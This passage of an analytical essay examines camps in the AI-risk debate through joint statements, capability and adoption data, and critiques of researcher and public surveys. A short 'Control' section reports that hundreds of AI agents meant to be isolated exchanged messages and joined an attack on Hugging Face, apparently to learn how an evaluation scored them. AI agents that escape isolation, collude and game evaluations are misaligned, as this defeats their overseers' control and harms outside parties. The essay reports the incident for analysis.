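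Across the existential-risk debate, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Forecasts made up nearly half of the disagreements over employment. For instance, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio doubts that the problem will correct itself. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people it hurts, which is a question of values.

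Values mattered most in the debate over relationships, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Eugenia Kuyda, who defends AI companions, says they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that, but he doesn't think comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person. The debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

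These results probably understate how much values divide the camps. The method compares optimists and pessimists on the same topic, but Question 4 is about which topic deserves priority. An ethics critic who thinks everyone should stop discussing extinction and talk about hiring software isn't taking the other side on X-risk. The study therefore supports the conclusion that people who argue about extinction rarely disagree over values, but not that the six camps rarely do.

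### The joint statement

In July 2025, people from both sides of the argument over whether AI is a normal technology spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The workshop led to a joint statement by the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

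Three of them concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Both also think things won't be normal if it arrives and people deploy it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, which is a clearer test of the framework than Narayanan's later "unless and until". The *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

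They also agreed that AI might still fail in 2029 at a chore like booking a flight to Paris, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. If 2028 looks ordinary, that will therefore be weak evidence about which of them is right.

In the statement published by Asterisk, the two sides expect very different futures but recommend many of the same precautions, including independent audits, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't run critical systems. They disagree about which safeguards will be enough later. *AI 2027* predicts that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman and so treats alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as helpful.

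### Capability

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend therefore can't show how horizons will change over the rest of 2026.

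Scores have risen even more sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-handling features designed by OpenAI (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison.

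Pessimists, moderates and iterative deployers can read this as support for answering yes to question 1, and e/acc supporters can read it as a reason for excitement. It is awkward for the ethics critics, who describe claims about superintelligence as hype. They can point out that the score depends heavily on what engineers build around the model, but a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still a lot of progress.

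High benchmark scores don't tell us much about whether AI is a normal technology. The joint statement says that AI might master even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, so a high score fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor object that test scores don't show whether AI can do a job. Time horizons, for example, are measured at a 50% success rate, which would get most employees fired. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) therefore proposes testing AI on long, messy tasks in the real world. If agents began to pass such tests about as fast as they pass ordinary ones, the skeptics would lose their best explanation for the gap between AI's test scores and its real-world effects.

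### Diffusion

The Census Bureau, asking the same question throughout, found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Most firms still didn't use AI even as the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

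Two readings are too few to show whether the share of firms using AI is growing by a constant amount or a constant proportion. If it keeps rising by 4 percentage points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by about 22% every eight months, that will take under three. The figure also counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganized its whole business around AI.

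Pessimists and moderates can accept that adoption is slow and still be worried, because the danger they describe starts inside AI companies. If AI did most AI research for several years and progress still didn't speed up much, that would be evidence against their view. Accelerationists blame restrictions for holding AI back. If firms in lightly regulated states adopted AI no faster than firms elsewhere, that would suggest the main obstacles are habits, training and old software, as the skeptics say. Ethics critics care more about who gets the benefits, which the Census figure doesn't measure.

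### Control

METR (2026) investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. It also found that about 700 joined the attack, and thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

Koçak and colleagues sum up the existential-risk debate as design versus emergence, or whether AI does what its makers can foresee or develops abilities and faults they can't. The attack fits both descriptions. OpenAI built a test that rewarded a high score and didn't isolate it properly, which is a design fault, but the cooperation among hundreds of agents emerged without anyone at OpenAI designing it.

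The attack is also relevant to FRI's best crux, which is whether an evaluator would find all three dangerous abilities by 2030. In 2023 the median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. After the attack, 1% looks much too low, but the question isn't settled, because a yes also requires agents to copy themselves and avoid being switched off. Even a clear yes would have raised the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe only to about 1%.

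Every camp can fit the attack into its own account, so it is more useful to ask what each would find hard to explain.

| Camp | How it can read the attack | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High-doom pessimists | Training produced behavior nobody wanted | Alignment methods developed on weak models keep working, without repair, on several much stronger generations |
| Moderate alignment researchers | A warning that people can study | Each generation defeats the methods that worked on the last one |
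| Iterative deployers | A fault found while the damage was small | Outsiders keep suffering from serious faults before the companies find them |
| Normal-technology skeptics | Poor isolation, which ordinary security can fix | Well-isolated agents keep escaping, or strong AGI is in use by 2035 |
| Accelerationists | An argument for better defenses, not for stopping | Attacks grow faster than defenses where AI is least restricted |
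| AI ethics critics | Harm by a company to people who never agreed to the test | An AI does great damage despite careful builders with no profit motive |

Most of these results could arrive within a few years. The pessimists' entry is harder to use, because they can say no test counts until an AI could defeat humanity. But if alignment methods continued to work through several large jumps in ability, it would be hard to keep claiming that the next jump would almost certainly make them fail.

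## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of ordinary researchers test whether the camps exist better than statements by famous participants, who may hold unusually consistent views because they argue about AI in public. Since answers can be correlated without forming distinct groups, a typology needs evidence that people cluster around a few combinations of answers, with relatively few in between, and that the same clusters appear in a second sample. Ideally, a person's cluster would also predict something that wasn't used to define it. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) ran this last kind of test on the American public, checking whether groups based on views of AI's risks also differed in their worries about road safety.

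### How latent class analysis looks for camps

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that infers hidden groups from patterns in survey answers. The researcher chooses how many groups there are, and a computer estimates how large each group is and how often its members agree with each statement. The computer starts with a guess, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. The method assumes that, within a group, knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help predict their other answers.

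The researcher then tries other numbers of groups and compares the fit. Adding groups nearly always improves the fit slightly, so the usual score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalizes each additional parameter the model estimates. Latent profile analysis applies the same method to numerical scales.

Suppose researchers split evenly into a worried group and an unworried group. In a survey, 80% of the worried group and 20% of the unworried group agree that AI will develop its own goals, and the same shares agree that people will be unable to switch it off. So 64% of the worried group (0.8²) and 4% of the unworried group (0.2²) agree with both statements, which is 34% of the whole sample.

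| | Agree that people can't switch it off | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI will develop its own goals | 34% | 16% |
| Disagree | 16% | 34% |

Half the sample agrees with each statement, so if the answers were unrelated, 25% would agree with both. The correlation is

(0.34 − 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36.

Now suppose there are no groups. Everyone sits somewhere on one bell-shaped scale of worry, with most people near the middle. A person's leaning on each statement is their position on the scale plus some random variation, and they agree if the result is above the midpoint. If the two leanings have a correlation of *r*, the share of people who agree with both statements is

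1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / 2π.

With *r* at about 0.54, this comes to 34%, and the rest of the table is the same. A correlation of 0.36 therefore can't show that there are two camps, however many people answer the survey.

Adding questions helps distinguish the two accounts, but slowly. With a third statement of the same kind, both accounts predict that 26% of people will agree with all three. Their predictions differ once there is a fourth statement. The two-group account predicts that about 15% will agree with exactly two of the four, while the single scale predicts about 19% because it puts more people in the middle. In a survey of a hundred people, chance alone typically moves such a figure by three or four percentage points, so telling the accounts apart would take roughly a thousand people.

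Six camps are even harder to find. The five questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so a survey yields 31 independent numbers. A model with six groups has to estimate five group sizes and 30 rates of agreement, or 35 numbers in total. This method therefore couldn't establish six groups from the five questions, even if every AI researcher answered them, unless someone fixed part of each camp's answers in advance. A sixth question would yield 63 independent numbers for 41 estimates.

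The method will also divide answers that vary along a continuous scale into groups, such as low, medium and high concern. A good study therefore checks whether groups fit the answers better than a continuous scale does.

### Field's tool and agent views

Field found his "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views by drawing a network of beliefs, connecting two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He reports no clustering method and no comparison with a single scale. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²).

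His two views could easily be the ends of one scale. Respondents who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave an average of 1.8 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4. Most respondents (57%) agreed that some AIs may have a welfare we should care about, but this belief was barely related to their other answers.

The averages by profession tell us a bit more about where people differ:

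| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives toward self-preservation will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

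Safety researchers differ clearly from the other respondents on whether people can switch an AI off, but hardly at all on whether it will want to preserve itself. This fits the evidence from LeCun and Yampolskiy that people disagree mostly about whether humans can correct a dangerous AI.

The column for safety researchers is based on very few people. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which matches 8 people out of 86, but their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered these questions. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on a statement, the average would have been 0.57 higher. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey.

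Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk comes partly from not knowing the research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, one of which was a news article that didn't mention extinction, and opinions hardly changed. He takes this as a sign that worldviews are robust. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so he would probably have missed a modest effect.

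### Five groups of AI scientists

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard did look for groups directly. In a 2025 article they applied latent profile analysis to a survey of 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
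| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical (high risks, low benefits) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists is the one that a division into doomers and boosters would leave out.

The data seem to come from the survey detailed in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), which has the same sample size and 8% response rate. Bao emailed 29,655 authors at American institutions in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various effects. The analysis used four benefits (to the economy, health, national security and the fight against terrorism) and four risks (inequality, too much power for some people, threats to liberty and lost jobs). It didn't include extinction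 or loss of control, so Yudkowsky and Gebru could have given much the same answers.

In the survey, scientists' ratings of the benefits accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of the risks. Describing their views would therefore take at least two scales, rather than a single one from enthusiastic to worried.

But most of these groups would appear even if benefits and risks were unrelated scales and people's answers didn't cluster. Dividing people into high and low on each scale gives positive, skeptical, ambivalent and indifferent groups. Bao chose five groups because that model made theoretical sense and had the lowest BIC. Those are reasons to prefer five groups to four or six, but they don't show that groups describe these scientists better than two scales would.

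The sizes of the groups also depend on the method. In 2022 Bao used latent class analysis and found that 41% were ambivalent, 23% supportive, 21% skeptical, 9% ambiguous and 6% indifferent. The ambivalent group stayed the same size in the 2025 article, but the skeptical group shrank by more than half and the ambiguous group more than tripled. The earlier analysis sorted the seven-point ratings into three bands, with "somewhat likely" as a band of its own, which may explain part of the change. The groups are probably not clearly separated, since a change of method moved so many people between them.

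Still, group membership predicts some other opinions. In the 2022 analysis, the skeptical scientists were more liberal than the rest and less satisfied with existing regulation. Their concern about AI worsening racial discrimination averaged 3.89 out of 5, compared with 2.37 for the supportive group. These views resemble those of AI ethics critics, but inequality was one of the risks that defined the skeptical group, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. When Bao asked whether advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks, the supportive group averaged 2.70 out of 5, a slight lean toward disagreement, so it was hardly accelerationist.

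In Bao's study, age, gender, political values, news habits, research field and other factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit.

### One top worry

O'Donovan and colleagues report the University College London (UCL) survey, which let researchers answer in their own words. The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

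Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues say this corrects the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about humans losing agency. Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 10.4%, about the same share as malicious use, though some answers may be in more than one category. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story".

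The same caution applies to the concerns of the ethics critics. Only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias, just above the 3.4% that mentioned existential risk. Anyone who concludes from the 3.4% that researchers don't care about extinction would have to conclude nearly the same about bias. But adding answers about concentrated power, inequality, the profit motive and technology companies brings the total for the ethics critics' concerns to as much as 17.5%.

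The conclusion about normal technology also goes beyond the data. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people misusing AI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment. But Karanam points out that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind, so "malicious use" could mean anything from fake videos to an engineered plague. About half of the sample (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, but those who agreed may not expect it soon. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of an AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

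Researchers' worries varied with their beliefs about AGI. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who didn't. Those who considered it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The same belief therefore goes with fear of AI in some people and impatience for it in others, much as in the LessWrong scheme, where doomers and boosters agree that AGI may be close.

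Other views were more widely shared than a division into camps would suggest. Two-thirds of the sample agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which is the central principle of the ethics critics' 2023 statement. Yet 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half held both views.

### A probability of catastrophe

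AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and analyzed 1,580 responses. Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

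*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the previous survey, a larger one conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives that survey's median answer to the general version of the question as 5% and its mean as 16.2%. The doubling of the median since then probably exaggerates the change. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their answers.

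Researchers' expected dates for advanced AI have changed too. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest survey that date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. This 56-year gap seems hard to explain, since machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do their jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. Answers this sensitive to wording can't be precise forecasts, and there is little reason to think the probabilities of extinction are more reliable.

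O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach. They say it treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for them to describe the risk differently. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings, which it blames partly on its own terse account of the 2022 survey.

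Self-selection may also skew the results, since about 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, and their average answer was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. A ten-minute email survey won't select people as strongly as an evening event does, but nobody knows how strong its selection effect is. Bao found few differences between people who answered the first email and those who needed reminders, which is mildly reassuring for that survey.

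Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it used. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of such companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But the organizers found people through their own contacts and admit that safety teams are overrepresented, so these estimates can't be taken as typical of staff at these companies.

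### Why a top worry and a probability differ

The UCL and AI Impacts results could both be right, even though they appear to conflict. For example, 1,000 researchers might each see a 10% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity and a 95% chance that it damages an election in the next few years. If each named the danger they thought most likely as their top worry, AI Impacts would report a median extinction risk of 10% and UCL would report that nobody's top worry was extinction.

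The questions also differ. AI Impacts asks about all future AI, without setting a date, and includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. UCL asked what worries respondents now. Asking for a number also makes every respondent consider the danger, including those who would never have brought it up.

It would be odd for a researcher to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and yet not think of it first among AI's risks. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked dangers by probability times damage would put extinction first. Such researchers may not really believe the 10%, or, like most people, they may worry more about harms they can already see. Neither survey shows which explanation is right. The AI Impacts results are best read as evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the risk of extinction,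 and the UCL results as evidence that few of them think of it first.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks separately in late 2025, so they did not have to choose between them. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Even with practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. The list includes both safety and ethics concerns, which counts against treating the two as rival causes.

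### Which camps the surveys could have found

| Survey | Camps it could have told apart | Camps it would have mixed up or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Pessimists and moderates from the rest, and accelerationists through a question about building AGI as fast as possible | Normal-technology skeptics and ethics critics, because no question ranked present harms |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | Ethics critics from people who see mostly benefits | Pessimists, because no question concerned losing control, and moderates and iterative deployers, who could both look ambivalent |
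| O’Donovan and colleagues | Ethics critics from people worried about control | Pessimists and moderates |
| AI Impacts | People with very high estimates of catastrophe from people with very low ones | Normal-technology skeptics, ethics critics and most accelerationists, who would all give low numbers |

A survey's sample size, like its wording, affects which camps it can detect. A camp that made up 1% of researchers would have about one member in Field's sample and 43 in UCL's. Accelerationists may be about that rare among researchers. In the UCL survey, 1.0% of answers expressed concern that progress might stall or pause, and 0.2% mentioned geopolitics, the tech right's main argument for developing AI quickly.

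Iterative deployers are the hardest camp to find in these surveys. They work mostly at AI companies, whose staff are scarce in the samples, and none of the four surveys asked whether careful companies should build the most advanced AI. The Pew Research Center defined experts more broadly, recruiting Americans who had written for or spoken at 21 AI conferences, including ones on business, policy and ethics. It could reach more ethics critics this way, but it didn't weight the answers to represent the field, so the survey can't show how large any camp is.

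Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority could include pessimists who want a treaty, moderates who want more time and iterative deployers who agree with Amodei about pacing. Separating these groups would require asking respondents what the extra time is for.

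## What public opinion and citation data show

Most of the public has never taken a side in the experts' argument, so any groups within it are unlikely to come from professional rivalry. Three studies have looked for such groups using latent class analysis, which infers hidden groups from patterns of answers.

### Risks and benefits in 2020

Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, divided 2,700 Americans by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give the date of the survey as 2020 and the sizes of its five groups:

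- The negative group (33.3%) thought the risks outweighed the benefits.
- The ambivalent group (28.5%) saw high risks and high benefits.
- The tepid group (24.0%) saw slightly more benefit than risk.
- The ambiguous group (7.5%) saw moderate risks and benefits.
- The indifferent group (6.6%) saw little of either.

No group was enthusiastic about AI, and the tepid group came closest to accelerationism. The negative group could include followers of Gebru, followers of Yudkowsky and people who dislike talking to machines.

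Some of the groups also don't seem sharply separated. The tepid group saw slightly more benefit than risk and the ambiguous group saw moderate amounts of both, so a small change in someone's answers could probably move them from one group to the other. Together, these two groups made up 31.5% of the sample.

### Four classes or one scale of worry?

Rafe and colleagues analyzed 5,255 adults' answers to nine questions from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six questions measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, lost human connection and lost jobs. The other three covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough. The table lists the four classes from least to most worried.

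| Class | Share | Usual answer to the six concerns | Distrust AI with important decisions | Say regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Varied, often "not too" or "not at all" | At most 62% | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% | 67% |

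The four classes' answers seem to differ only in degree of worry, although their names suggest different outlooks. Rafe and colleagues, however, call the classes "qualitatively distinct" and say that Americans' views don't lie along one continuum.

The measures of fit don't settle on four classes. On the BIC, a lower score is better:

| Number of classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
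| BIC | 114,064 | 103,665 | 100,067 | 98,939 | 98,252 | 97,686 | 97,584 |
| Improvement | – | 10,399 | 3,598 | 1,128 | 687 | 566 | 102 |

The score was still improving at seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and because one class in the five-class version had only 1.5% of the sample. Those are sensible reasons for designing a publicity campaign for self-driving cars around four groups, which was one of their aims, but they don't show that there are four kinds of people. If people varied along a continuous scale, the scores would follow much the same pattern, because more classes approximate a continuous scale more closely.

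The method's assumption that answers are unrelated within a class also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues plausibly blame the shared answer format of the six concern questions. But answers would also correlate if the classes were slices of one scale, because people within a class would still differ in how worried they were. None of the paper's four robustness checks compares the classes with a continuous scale.

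The classes passed the road-safety test, since people in the two more worried classes saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious local problems than people in the other two did. But a single scale would pass this test too, just as four classes of adults sorted by height would reliably differ in shoe size. Some people may also tend to choose the strongest answer on any survey.

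One result counts against a single scale. When Pew asked whether AI or humans drive better, the Moderate Skeptics favored humans most, ahead of both more worried classes. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the group's distrust of AI, which they say was the second highest. But by their own figures it ranks third at best, behind the Concerned Pragmatists and Extreme Alarm, so the result remains unexplained.

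Nearly a third of Americans fall into the "Extreme Alarm" class. Its members were most concerned about impersonation and the misuse of personal information, with 94% extremely concerned about each. Pew's nine questions didn't mention extinction or loss of control, so being in this class doesn't show that someone is a high-doom pessimist. The class's main concerns are closer to those of the ethics critics, though people alarmed about privacy don't necessarily distrust talk of extinction.

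### Beliefs about who gains

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to finding differences in kind. It reports a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from an opt-in panel and analyzes the 5,027 with complete data. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that used generative AI, and then predicted the effect on profits, demand for the company's products, their quality, their price, workers' skills, inequality within occupations, wages and employment.

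| Class | Share | Main belief |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while workers and consumers lose |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI improves products and makes workers better at their jobs |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything |

These classes are harder to line up on one scale. Complementers and Substituters expect AI to push product quality in opposite directions, but both tend to expect higher prices and less hiring. The Skeptics expect little change, which would put them in the middle, but they gave the least support to most of the ten proposed policies. The Uncertains don't fit on the scale at all, though their "don't know" answers may reflect a lack of information more than a distinct view of AI.

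The number of classes was again partly a judgment. Borwein and colleagues compared several versions and chose four classes because adding more improved the fit by less and because the four made sense.

None of the classes matches a named camp well. The Skeptics expect much less of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, who compare it to electricity. The Complementers are too worried about hiring to be accelerationists, and regulating AI was one of the most popular policies in every class. The Substituters share the ethics critics' account of who gains and who loses, and they were more likely than Complementers to want AI taxed and regulated. But they were more likely to want less immigration, which the ethics critics don't call for.

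The Substituters resemble the coalition that Sanders and Bannon briefly formed in September 2026 in that they draw from both the left and the right. American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadian Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. Borwein and colleagues warn that Trump's later alliance with the AI companies may have changed the American pattern.

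### McKinsey's headcount

McKinsey started from the other end, with types that already existed. Hoffman's book prompted McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace*, the consulting firm's report on AI at work, and the firm applied his four types to American employees. According to McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI*, it surveyed 3,002 of them in October and November 2024. McKinsey gives one statement for each type:

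| Type | Statement about generative AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | It won't align with human values, however people deploy it | 4% |
| Gloomer | Above all, it needs close monitoring and control | 37% |
| Bloomer | People should develop it iteratively, with diverse input | 39% |
| Zoomer | Developers should be in charge, to maximize speed | 20% |

McKinsey says that respondents "identify as" one of the types, which suggests that they chose the statement closest to their own view. But a doomer who accepts the first statement has good reason to want the gloomer's close monitoring, and a bloomer could want it too. If employees could give only one answer, the format separated people who might have agreed with two or three of the statements.

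Sorting people this way can't show that the types exist, because everyone who answers ends up in one of them. Suppose employees are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, with no clusters. Four statements sit at 0, 8, 74 and 86, and each person picks the nearest. The boundaries fall halfway between the statements, at 4, 41 and 80, so the four shares are 4%, 37%, 39% and 20%, the same as McKinsey's figures.

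Differences between the types are also weak evidence that they are separate groups. McKinsey found that 16% of doomers and 67% of zoomers had extensive familiarity with generative AI, but people at opposite ends of a smooth scale would differ too. Latent class analysis can also split a smooth scale into groups, as the Pew study shows, but it at least lets researchers check whether one group fits the data as well as four.

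A survey can show that few people accept a particular statement, but the result depends on the wording. McKinsey classified 4% of employees as doomers about two months after Pew's survey, in which 29% of adults fell into the Extreme Alarm group. Employees aren't a cross-section of adults, but differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap.

### Who writes papers with whom

Published papers record what researchers do rather than what they say in a survey. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence.

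The researchers searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They classified papers that matched only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers that matched both as mixed. For example, a paper about jailbreaking a chatbot (a safety term) to make it produce hate speech (an ethics term) would be mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. The researchers then labeled authors by the keywords in their papers and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

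In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If authors had chosen partners regardless of field, the figure would be about 51%, given the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors. The method exaggerates this difference because it labels authors partly by the papers they wrote together, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Two people who have only published with each other always will. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this.

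The figure is also weak evidence about people who work in both fields. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. The published percentages (73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall) are exactly consistent with a count that included only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that very few people connect the fields. They found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics authors pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people link many of the others, so nearly all of this concentration would exist even if the division between safety and ethics were arbitrary.

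The distances between authors are more surprising. The table shows what share of pairs a chain of at most five collaborations could connect.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would have been connected. The actual share was lower, so the fields are somewhat separate. But an ethics author was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a given safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics research appears to be many small circles of collaborators rather than the single group that "camp" suggests.

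### What the two fields write about

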